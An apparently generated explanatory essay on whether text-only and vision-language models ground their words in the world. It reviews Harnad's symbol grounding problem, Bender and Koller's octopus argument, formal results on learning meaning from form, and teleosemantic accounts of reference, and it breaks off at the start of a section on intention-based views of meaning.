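# Do language models trained on text and images ground their words in the world?

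## What it means for a word to be grounded

Grounding is the connection between a word and what it is about in the world. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over it for decades, and the argument now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn words from enormous amounts of text. A competent speaker can use the word "red" correctly among other words, saying, for example, that red is a colour, that it is closer to orange than to blue, that ripe tomatoes are red, and that nothing is red all over and green all over at once. She can also apply the word to things, such as by picking the red buttons out of a tray.

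The philosopher Diego Marconi calls the ability to relate words to other words inferential competence. He calls the ability to apply words to objects referential competence, as a Brains Blog note on *lexical competence* explains. The two abilities develop together in most people, but brain injury may separate them. The review *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence* describes patient data that fit a double dissociation, in which some patients lose only the first ability and others lose only the second. So even in humans, giving a good definition of a word is weak evidence of being able to identify what it refers to.

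A text-only model, meaning a language model trained on text without images, sound or action data, clearly has much of the first ability. Distributional competence is skill that rests only on which words and sentences a word occurs with. The open question is whether such a model has any skill beyond that, and whether adding images changes the answer.

### The learner with only a dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about the artificial intelligence programs of the day, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Any meaning in the output came from the people reading it. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

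Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings of characters. If Chinese is the learner's second language, the task is hard, though codebreakers manage something like it because they already have a first language and know what people tend to write about. If Chinese is to be the learner's first language, Harnad thought the task impossible, and a footnote adds that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. That footnote is why his 1990 paper still matters for language models, which train on something much closer to a library than a dictionary.

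*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) gives an exact description of the circle in the dictionary. It uses a toy dictionary that defines "apple" as "red fruit", so a reader who knows "red" and "fruit" can learn "apple" from its entry. If the dictionary also defined "red" as "the colour of an apple", the two definitions would form a circle, and a reader who knew neither word could not learn either by look-up. A grounding set is a set of words that a reader can start from to learn every other word in the dictionary by look-up alone, and it has to include at least one word from every such circle.

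*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) estimates how many words must be grounded before definitions can supply the rest. It treats four dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Repeatedly removing the words that define no remaining word leaves about 10% of the dictionary. The smallest grounding sets contain about 1%, or a few hundred words in a dictionary of 47,000, and very many different sets have that minimum size. The analysis ignores grammar and uses only the first sense of each word, so the 1% should not be read as the number of words a learner would need. Still, it suggests that definitions could in principle supply the meanings of all but a few hundred words, which would have to be grounded some other way.

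Harnad answered that those last words must attach to the senses. To tell two horses apart, a person needs only a sort of internal copy of the image each one casts on the retina. To call something a horse, they also need a detector that keeps the features separating horses from mules and donkeys and drops the rest. Someone with detectors for "horse" and "stripes" can then use the definition "zebra = horse + stripes" to recognise the first zebra they see. Harnad also proposed a behavioural test of whether a whole system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, which it could not pass through conversation alone.

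Some words don't need grounding of this kind. The blogger jackmastermind, in *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, points out that a description of how a rook moves fully explains what "rook" means, but that an equally full description of how the Chinese word for "dog" behaves among other Chinese words wouldn't tell an English reader that it is about dogs. Pointing doesn't completely settle what a word means either, because someone who says the Chinese word while pointing at a golden retriever might mean "dog", "golden retriever", "animal" or "happy".

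### Five senses of one word

Language models do not shuffle symbols by explicit rules. They compute over vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the vector that a model computes internally for a word, sentence or image is its representation of that item. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the switch from symbols to numbers does not by itself get anyone off the merry-go-round. They also found that people in this debate use "grounding" in five senses:

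- Referential grounding connects a representation to a particular thing or property in the world, as "Paris" connects to the city, without an interpreter supplying the link.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory and motor representations inside the same system, as "football" might connect to the feel of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried" and "male".
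- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they check and adjust until they mean the same thing by a word.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of facts, such as the medical rules in a program for diagnosing infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the referential sense answers Harnad's question, because the other four tie representations to further representations, whose own link to the world still needs explaining. For example, something must make a mental picture of a football about footballs. They criticize Harnad's sensory proposal for this reason. That seems a little harsh, because his 1990 paper does say that the detectors connect to objects causally, through a history of dealing with them. Harnad replied in a post titled *Vector Grounding?* that the two were discussing something other than what he had meant. He distinguishes direct grounding, through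 one's own experience, from indirect grounding, through other people's words.

Whether a model's words count as grounded can depend on the definition used. A text-only model has no senses, so no experiment is needed to show that its words lack sensorimotor grounding. Whether they have referential grounding is an open question, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think such a model can qualify if its internal states carry information about the world and training selected them for doing so. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, sets a far stricter standard, treating grounding as something organisms achieve by living among things, as a cat does when it tracks a mouse. On this view, no test conducted purely in language could distinguish grounding from sufficiently good mastery of language, a worry one can share without accepting the theory.

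It is also unsettled how much people rely on sensorimotor grounding. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* reviews experiments in which people read a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall" and then confirm whether a pictured object appeared in it. They are generally faster when the pictured nail is horizontal, although the sentence never mentions its direction. Readers evidently call up some sensory detail. Trott adds that this result alone cannot show that they need the detail to understand the sentence, and the evidence that they need it is patchier. If the detail is only a by-product of understanding, its absence from a language model is weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand.

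### How the models learn

A text-only model learns by predicting the next word. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. It uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely next time.

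Suppose the text is "The ripe tomato was red", and after "was" the model gives "red" a probability of 0.20. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the penalty to 1.39. Over billions of words, such adjustments bring the vectors for words that occur in similar contexts, such as "red" and "crimson", close together. Linguists in the 1950s had already proposed that the contexts in which a word occurs reveal much of its meaning.

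Training on text gives a model a record of what people wrote, many of them after looking at tomatoes, but nothing red itself. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable to examine whether such a record can be enough to ground a word.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a common design, software cuts the image into small squares. For example, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares. A network called a vision encoder turns the squares into vectors, and another learned step makes these vectors the same length as those for word tokens. The model then puts the image vectors in one sequence with the vectors of the question, and its language part processes the whole sequence and predicts the answer token by token. Xie and Alanwar (2026)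 report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that most systems handling images, audio or robot actions work broadly this way, with a language model as the backbone.

So the model does receive input caused partly by light from a tomato. But in this design the training target is still text. Training rewards a correct caption or answer, and the reward is the same whether the model got the answer from the image vectors or from the wording of the question.

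The leading models of 2026 are multimodal, meaning they take in images, and often sound, as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière, looking back in 2026 on their original preprint, list this among the main changes since 2023. As a result, evidence about what models can learn from text alone has to come from older or smaller models. When one of these models fails, the cause may be its size or age rather than the lack of images. Successes are easier to interpret because images can't have contributed to them.

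### Comparing two systems by their distances

Many of the experiments compare a language model with a very different system, such as a vision model or a group of people. The 40th number in one model's vector has no counterpart in the other system, so the two can't be compared part by part. Representational similarity analysis compares distances instead. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of items within each system, then checks whether the same pairs are close or distant in both. The review *Representational geometry* calls this a "trick" because it removes the need to match parts.

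The words "red", "orange", "green" and "blue" make six pairs. In this example, the first system is a text-only model, and the distance between the words in each pair is computed from its vectors. The second is a group of people who have rated how different the two colours in each pair look, on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

| Pair | Distance in the model | Rank | Distance for people | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
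|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| green–blue | 0.30 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| red–blue | 0.35 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| red–green | 0.40 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| orange–green | 0.55 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| orange–blue | 0.70 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The two scales differ, so the comparison uses only the order of the pairs. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and S is the sum of the last column. With n = 6 and S = 6, the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. A value of 1 would mean the two orders are identical, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. The study *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* applied the same method to networks and brain scans. It defined the distance between two sounds as 1 minus the correlation between the responses they evoked.

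To judge whether 0.83 is high, researchers usually shuffle the labels in one system many times and count how often the shuffled labels score at least as high. Four words allow only 24 arrangements, including the true one, so that proportion cannot fall below 1 in 24, about 4%. Real studies need many more items, and a hundred words give 4,950 pairs.

The method can miss an error that matters a good deal for grounding. If someone moves every name on a wheel of evenly spaced colours one place round, the distances between names stay the same, so the correlation with the original wheel is a perfect 1 even though every name is now on the wrong colour. Real colours are less regular, which leaves less room for such a mix-up. Even so, a high correlation is evidence that a system has the relations among colours right, but it does not establish that the system could pick out the red button.

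### Other ways to get the right answer

A text-only model that answers "red" when asked about ripe tomatoes may be reproducing a description from its training text. In Harnad's zebra example, a description can ground the word because the learner can already recognise horses and stripes, but a model can repeat the same description with no link to either. To rule out repetition, a test has to ask for something the training text does not spell out, such as a relation that follows from many scattered remarks but appears in none of them.

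With pictures, the more common problem is that a model's prior, meaning what it expects before seeing the image, happens to be right. If a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a dog and asked how many legs the dog has, "four" will nearly always be correct, whether or not the model used the image. Xie and Alanwar cite several studies in which vision-language models often answered without using the image. In their own experiments, they gave six such models images and text that conflicted. Many answers copied the text, although the models did shift towards the more reliable source, but less than an ideal observer would. An experimenter can test whether a model uses the picture by removing it and measuring how far the score drops, or by altering it so that the usual answer is wrong.

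Test questions can also leak into a later model's training data, because researchers publish them, often with the answers. A correct answer may then show only that the model was trained on that question. Researchers can avoid this by using questions that were written after the training data were collected or kept off the internet. However, a model can still answer new questions from its priors. If a new photograph shows an ordinary dog, the model can guess that the dog has four legs without using the image.

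## The octopus argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

By 2020, language models such as BERT and GPT-2 were doing well on many tests, and some researchers had begun to write that the models "understood" language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that this was wrong because a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, however much text it gets. They identified the obstacle as Harnad's symbol grounding problem, but aimed their argument at systems that learn from statistics.

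The octopus argument starts from definitions. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, such as getting someone to open a window, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between the two, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that speakers can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

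An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across every use. Bender and Koller do not choose among theories of what conventional meanings are, and require only that each one have an interpretation, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true of some model of the world. So conventional meaning also connects language to something outside it, though that thing need not be physical and can be a bank account or an imaginary world.

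### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns. In time, it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and answers A, posing as B.

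The octopus can manage small talk, because those messages only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with anything, but B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to messages that looked similar, so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that this is because A supplies the meaning herself, as people do whenever they read English sentences. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus's reply would reveal that it isn't B. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, one of its answers was to punch the bear and then run to the store.

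The argument behind the story can be written as six steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A text-only model trains on form and nothing else.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. So a text-only model cannot learn meaning.
5. Some new situations call for responses that a system cannot keep producing without that relation.
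6. So a text-only model will eventually fail in a way that people can notice.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Even if meaning is defined as a link to things outside language, a learner might still be able to work out that link from text, since people often use effects to infer things they have never observed.

Bender and Koller defend the premise with two narrower cases. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees what any program does when it runs. It is then asked to execute a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and many unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests look unfair, and their point is that the unfairness comes from what the training data lack.

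Bender and Koller also cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television or radio. This is evidence about how infants learn, but it doesn't settle how much a different kind of learner could learn from text.

They argue that more text would not help the octopus. People keep having new things to say about a changing world, so it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But that follows only if a learner without access to meaning can only memorise. Someone who has learned the rule for addition doesn't need a list of every sum, and a learner that found general rules in the messages wouldn't need a list of every message and reply.

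### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

One reply to the octopus argument is to reject the definition in premise 1. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that the octopus test assumes that meaning is determined by reference, the link from a word to the things it picks out. Nobody has come across a perpetual motion machine or an aphid-sized accordion, yet both phrases are easy to understand. Bender and Koller could probably accept these examples, since they allow intents about imaginary worlds.

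The postage stamp is a better example because it is an ordinary object. A country could make its stamps from clear glass or make them bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has thought through all these possibilities, but the stamps all have the same role. Someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, a view that philosophers call conceptual role theory. If that is right, finding out whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data cannot settle the question.

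They still treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so the octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but may have much of the rest.

The stamp example shows that the word "stamp" does not get its meaning from a mental picture of typical stamps. But the word's role may still depend on some link to the world, because people have dealt with payment, letters and delivery. The shifted colour wheel also shows that the same relations can hold among more than one set of things.

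*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what counts as meaning, using a distinction from the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in what Frege called sense, roughly the way each phrase presents the planet. If meaning is only reference, a text-only model's representations have no meaning unless they gain reference by some indirect route. If meaning includes sense, they may have some meaning.

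In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) argues that there is no grounding problem to solve. He says the problem comes from a theory on which thinking is the manipulation of unconscious inner symbols. Nobody talks in those symbols, so something else has to give them meaning. Correspondence theories, on which a word has meaning because it maps onto a thing, extended the problem to ordinary language. Gubelmann prefers a pragmatic theory, on which sentences have meaning because a community follows norms for using them correctly. People can use "this is a dog" to claim that something they are pointing at is a dog, while "tkr br drkg" has no use. When people follow these norms, they leave patterns in text, and a model can infer the norms from them.

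His example seems to raise the same problem again, though, because the norm for "this is a dog" concerns dogs. A model that has learned which sentences people write around that sentence has learned part of the norm. Bender and Koller were more or less asking whether it has also learned the part that connects the sentence to dogs.

### What assertions in a text reveal

Someone who accepts the definition can still dispute premise 3. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who predicted the motions of the planets before they understood them. He thinks an octopus that considered every theory of life above the water and kept the simplest one that explained the messages might end up with a fairly good theory. Unlike the octopus, though, the astronomers could see what they were theorising about. In his exercises for students,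 Guerzhoy lets the octopus start from the tides, which it shares with the islanders, but he calls this "cheating" and asks whether it could start from constants such as π instead.

Text can also contain clues to its own meaning. A programmer who has written "x = 3" may add a test asserting that x equals 3. Programmers mostly expect their tests to pass, so the test is evidence that the two expressions have the same value. Similarly, in English, a reader who trusts the sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" can learn that the two descriptions refer to the same animal. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could work out what Java means from such tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to recognise them, which they count as partial grounding.

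Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much an ideal learner could learn about meaning from such clues. They give the learner an assertion oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of the form "Do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" The learner uses the answers to compute a representation of each expression. A separate program then receives two representations and a context, and must determine without the oracle whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the program is always right, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

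The learner can do this for any language that is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. In a toy language of whole numbers and sums, for example, the learner represents "2+2" by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asking the oracle whether each one matches "2+2". The first match is "4", so the learner stores the position of "4" in the list. For "1+3" it stops at the same position, so the second program can detect that the two sums are equal. The search always ends because every expression matches itself, and transparency guarantees that a match in one context holds in the others.

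This learner can determine which expressions are equal, but it could not distinguish a language about numbers from a language about something else with the same pattern of equalities. Merrill and colleagues accept this, and write that if meaning is a matter of identifying things in the world, an ungrounded system cannot understand meaning. Their theorem concerns only whether such a system can emulate understanding.

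A word's value can also depend on its context. In a simplified version of their construction, each message gives a number followed by the word "low", which is true if the number is below a cutoff. The cutoff can be any whole number, or there may be none, in which case "low" is always true. The learner doesn't know which of these languages it has been given, but it can ask, for any number, whether "low" has the same value as "true". It might ask about 3, 40 and 500 and get a yes each time.

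| Number in the message | "Low" if there is no cutoff | "Low" if the cutoff is 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | true | true |
| 40 | true | true |
| 500 | true | true |
| 501 | true | false |

The answers fit both languages, which differ from 501 onwards. Asking about 501 as well would not settle the question, because a cutoff of 502 would still fit. If there is no cutoff, the learner can never ask enough questions to be sure, but a computation has to stop at some point. Emulation therefore becomes uncomputable, meaning that no program can emulate every language in this family.

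This result supports the octopus argument less than it may seem to. A person given only the same answers could not solve the problem either. The result also depends on numbers having no upper limit and on a standard that allows no mistakes. If the messages only went up to 1,000, the learner could find the cutoff in about ten questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder to learn, if anything. They leave a definition that tolerates errors to future work.

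Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained a small model built like GPT-2 on lines stating that two logical formulas have the same value. The formulas combined "true" and "false" using "and", "or" and "not", and no line gave a formula's value as simply "true" or "false". The model then evaluated formulas it had not seen with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

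In a second version of the language, "not true" could flip the value of "true" elsewhere in the formula, so values depended on context. Average accuracy fell to 91% and varied much more with the wording of the test. A model built like RoBERTa, which learns by filling in blanks, fell from 95% to chance.

If the meaning of a formula is its value, premise 3 is false for this tiny language. The model learned to evaluate formulas from form alone, without being equipped to recognise assertions. But the training text was unusually helpful, because every line was true, and for every line "a=b" the data also contained "b=a", "a=a" and "b=b". When Wu and colleagues left out those extra lines, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property out of a model's representations) could no longer distinguish equal formulas from unequal ones.

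English also depends heavily on context. Superman is Clark Kent, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while the same sentence about Clark Kent is false. Wu and colleagues found no sign that GPT-2 or BERT represented this kind of difference, but that is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

### Using other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, grant that models are often right about the world but deny that this amounts to grounding. They argue that models get round the symbol grounding problem, without solving it, by using texts written by people. Those people have already connected words to things by seeing them, handling them and being accountable for what they say about them.

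The paper sets this out in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects joined by arrows. Two routes lead from a person's question to a set of propositions about the world. In one, the person consults texts and interprets them. In the other, the person prompts a model and interprets the text it produces. Only people have another arrow, for experience, which runs directly to the world.

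An answer is sound if every proposition in it belongs to the set that the human route produces. For the question of what photosynthesis needs, that set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is a sound answer, though incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because the proposition about soil is not in the set, which makes it a hallucination. A refusal gives the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so refusals are always sound.

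This usefully separates strings from the propositions that people read into them. It also gives a precise condition for answering an ambiguous prompt safely, which is that the answer must hold on every reading. "Hallucination" here means unsupported output, which can still be true. In one example, a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna gives correct help with Python code, and this counts as a failure because the company's documents contain nothing about Python.

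However, the mathematics does not establish that models lack grounding, because the missing experience arrow is an assumption and the step from string to proposition is defined as the human reader's. Under that definition, no output could count as the model meaning something. The diagram also allows for a model whose answers are always sound, so it does not support Floridi and colleagues' claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

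These conclusions rest on ordinary philosophical argument. Floridi and colleagues answer Piantadosi and Hill by saying that human conceptual roles themselves depend on the senses and on social practice. They answer Gubelmann by saying that taking part in a norm requires giving reasons and bearing responsibility, whereas training only adjusts a model's parameters. They also treat photographs and sensor readings as more human-made content, so in their view giving a model a camera would not help. One could ask why signals from a retina should do any better. They answer that people have experience and machines only process representations, a claim the diagram neither supports nor undermines.

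### The prediction and the verdict

The octopus story conflates two claims. The first is that a text-only model will fail in new situations, which experiments can test. The second is that the model's words mean nothing even when it succeeds.

The prediction has held up poorly where Bender and Koller made it specific. GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they expected that no pure language model could. Guerzhoy points to small models that have since learned addition, and Wu and colleagues present their logic experiment as a direct reply.

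Bender and Koller also expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in written conversation. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites an experiment in which a language model passed a Turing test. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because they could say that any test a model passed wasn't sensitive enough. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so an argument about systems trained only on form arguably doesn't apply to these chatbots.

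The bear attack is a poor test of whether the octopus knows what words refer to. Gubelmann imagines that the octopus also overhears two other islanders, expert bear fighters who talk only about fighting bears. After enough listening, it could give A excellent advice without having connected any word to a thing. Most people understand A's plea but don't know how to fight a bear with sticks. Giving a good answer therefore depends on having heard about bear fighting, and is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

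Success cannot settle the verdict, though, because it can always be redescribed as success without meaning. Bender and Koller do this themselves when they discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary systems, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, but perhaps it would show instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. *Large language models have learned to use language* quotes Bender and a new co-author, Hanna, still writing in 2025 that language models have neither understanding nor communicative intent.

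Some of their opponents also separate the two claims. In workshop slides, Gubelmann (2024) sees no limit in principle to what models can do with language, but adds that this does not mean they understand it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Much of that split could come from people meaning different things by "understand".

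A fairer test of the prediction would depend on the link between words and things. The case of the unlabelled photographs comes close to such a test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that word vectors from language models can be mapped onto vectors from vision models well enough to retrieve the right visual concepts. If a model could find that mapping without any paired examples, it would seriously weaken premise 3. Floridi and colleagues would not be persuaded, because they regard the photographs as only more content.

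## The argument that a text-trained model's words can refer

Bender and Koller argue that a text-only model has no link from words to things, but they say little about what such a link consists of. Coelho Mollo and Millière address this gap using teleosemantics, a theory that philosophers developed for animal brains. They argue that some models trained only on text meet its requirements.

### What makes an internal state about something

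Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and tree rings similarly carry information about a tree's age. But smoke isn't about fire in the way a belief is. One sign of this is that smoke can't be mistaken. If someone sees smoke from a theatre's smoke machine and infers that there is a fire, only that person is mistaken.

When a fly crosses a frog's view, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. The same cells sometimes fire at an airgun pellet. Frogs whose cells fired mainly at flies ate better and had more offspring, so the cells exist today because they carried information about flies that the frog could use. Carrying that information is their function, just as pumping blood is the heart's function, and they fail to perform it when they fire at a pellet. Teleosemantics generalises this idea, holding that an internal state is about something if it carries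 information about that thing and selection preserved it for doing so. This selection can happen through evolution or, in some versions of the theory, through learning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière state two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must "stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world", and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying this information.

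Neither condition requires the states to be right most of the time. Rustling leaves may set off nine in ten of a rabbit's predator alarms, because missing a fox is far more dangerous than a false alarm, but the detector's function is still to detect predators. The conditions don't require consciousness or understanding either, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models have them.

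The conditions concern a system's history, so its behaviour alone cannot settle whether it meets them. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of a trained chatbot. The two models would respond identically to every question, but only the trained one could have states with functions. Philosophers have argued for decades about the human version of this case, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes in a swamp.

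### How training could supply the function

The information condition is the easier one to meet. Many of the people who wrote about fire had seen fires, so patterns in their text carry information about fire. A model gets this information through other people, but humans learn much of what they know that way too. Most people who talk about enriched uranium, for example, have never been near any. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only model differs substantially from an animal because it depends on such second-hand links for everything.

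The selection condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next word whether or not the text is true. On a page by someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings, the right prediction is often a false sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on later training.

To fine-tune a chatbot on human preferences, developers have workers rank several answers to the same question by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They train a second model to predict the rankings, then use its scores as the reward in further training of the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot, when asked for the capital of Australia, sometimes answers "Sydney" and sometimes "Canberra". If workers rank "Canberra" higher, training strengthens whatever internal states carry information about which city is the capital. Those states persist because they help the model give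 true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on Australia. So if the fine-tuned model still answers "Sydney", it has misrepresented a fact about Australia, not merely predicted text poorly.

However, workers can reward only what they believe to be true, so a state that tracked their beliefs would earn at least as much reward as one that tracked the facts. A similar problem arises with frogs. A detector for small dark moving things would have fed them about as well as a detector for flies, and supporters of teleosemantics disagree about which of these the frog's cells represent. For a chatbot, tracking beliefs and tracking facts would lead to different answers on questions that workers commonly get wrong, and there the training favours the workers' mistake. Developers can avoid relying on opinion by using problems that a computer can check, such as whether a piece of code runs, but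 these cover only some subjects.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can be enough for words to refer, and their clearest example is board games. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network, on lists of moves from the game Othello without showing it a board or the rules. A player can place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. The researchers found internal states that tracked the position, and altering those states changed the network's predicted moves accordingly. The states presumably persisted through training because tracking the position improved the predictions.

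A model trained on Othello moves does seem to track the position on the board, but the game is an unusually favourable case. The earlier moves completely determine which moves are legal, whereas nothing so strict connects a text about elms to actual elms. The games can also come from a program that picks legal moves at random. The position was then never on a physical board, and tracking it is more like doing a calculation than observing an object.

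A model can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to its parameters. A user might list some colour names with the red, green and blue values a screen uses to display them, then ask for the values of a colour that isn't on the list. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples set a standard of success that depends on the colours themselves, and that the model's states can acquire the function of meeting that standard, though only until the prompt ends. They cite research that finds learning from a prompt equivalent to a form of ordinary training. The claim about prompts seems the weakest part of their argument, because nothing in a prompt obviously preserves some internal states rather than others because they succeeded.

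### Why images and bodies are not enough

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, then images and a body are not necessary for referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they aren't sufficient either. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network's words would have plenty of sensorimotor grounding, but its training, like next-word prediction, would reward it only for continuing a record that people had produced.

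In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and separate software moves the robot, but the language model gets no further training from the robot's successes and failures. Attaching the model to a robot therefore doesn't change what functions its states have.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also count CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with their captions, as a poor candidate, because they think its training gives its states no functions that involve the world. This is harder to accept, because to match a photograph with "a dog on a beach", CLIP needs states that carry information about whether the photograph shows a dog, and training strengthens the states that help. If predicting moves can give a state the function of tracking an Othello position, matching captions can presumably give one the function of tracking dogs.

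In their blog post, they keep the conclusion about images and bodies but use newer examples. They now think the most interesting systems are models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and robot movements together, so that training preserves some states because they help the robot act successfully. They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states are about things in the world but don't match human concepts. A state that helps predict the word "elm" might track some mixture of trees, street names and horror films. In that case, meeting both conditions would not be enough to make the model's "elm" refer to elms.

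### Whether the model only borrows its contact with the world

Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog with a bad detector goes hungry, so the animal that carries the information also suffers from the errors. With a chatbot, a human worker who has dealt with the world decides what counts as an error, and the model receives only a score for a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the worker's. He thinks teleosemantics works for animals because they are already in direct contact with their surroundings, a precondition nobody needed to state before language models.

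A sniffer dog's handler decides what counts as success and hands out the treats, and the dog has no stake of its own in finding explosives. Its alert still seems to be about explosives, so having someone else set the standard of success doesn't by itself rule out reference. But the dog smells the explosives, and the other half of Cojocariu's objection is that a language model has no such contact.

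He distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. If the fly disappears, the frog's cells stop firing, but if every fire on Earth went out, a trained model's parameters would stay the same. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model trained on Earth. The settlers come to use "outside" to mean a place with no air to breathe, but the model keeps suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until a new version is trained on the settlers' own writing.

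The story shows that the model's information is out of date, but its words could still refer. An uncle on Earth who didn't know where the settlers had gone might write to them with the same advice, and his words would refer. People also refer to Aristotle, although only causal ancestry connects their words to him. Cojocariu could reply that the uncle learned other words by dealing directly with things, while the model learned none that way. He would then have to show that a system must learn some words that way before any of its words can refer, which is close to what Harnad thought about the dictionary. Calling this requirement a hidden precondition of teleosemantics does not establish it.

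Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera would not be enough, though for a different reason. He thinks a creature with something at stake has to have the experience, one encounter at a time, whereas training processes large batches of data in parallel.

He also reports that a model's vectors for a word cluster more tightly in sentences about encounters, such as "the dog jumped onto the couch", than in generalisations such as "dogs are social animals". He takes this to be a trace of the writers' experience, which the model copied without having any experience of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière could equally count it as information about the world that training preserved, so the finding doesn't favour either side.

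### Whether meaning needs an intention

If a sentence needs an intention behind it to be meaningful, a model could have internal states about the world and still produce meaningless sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have.

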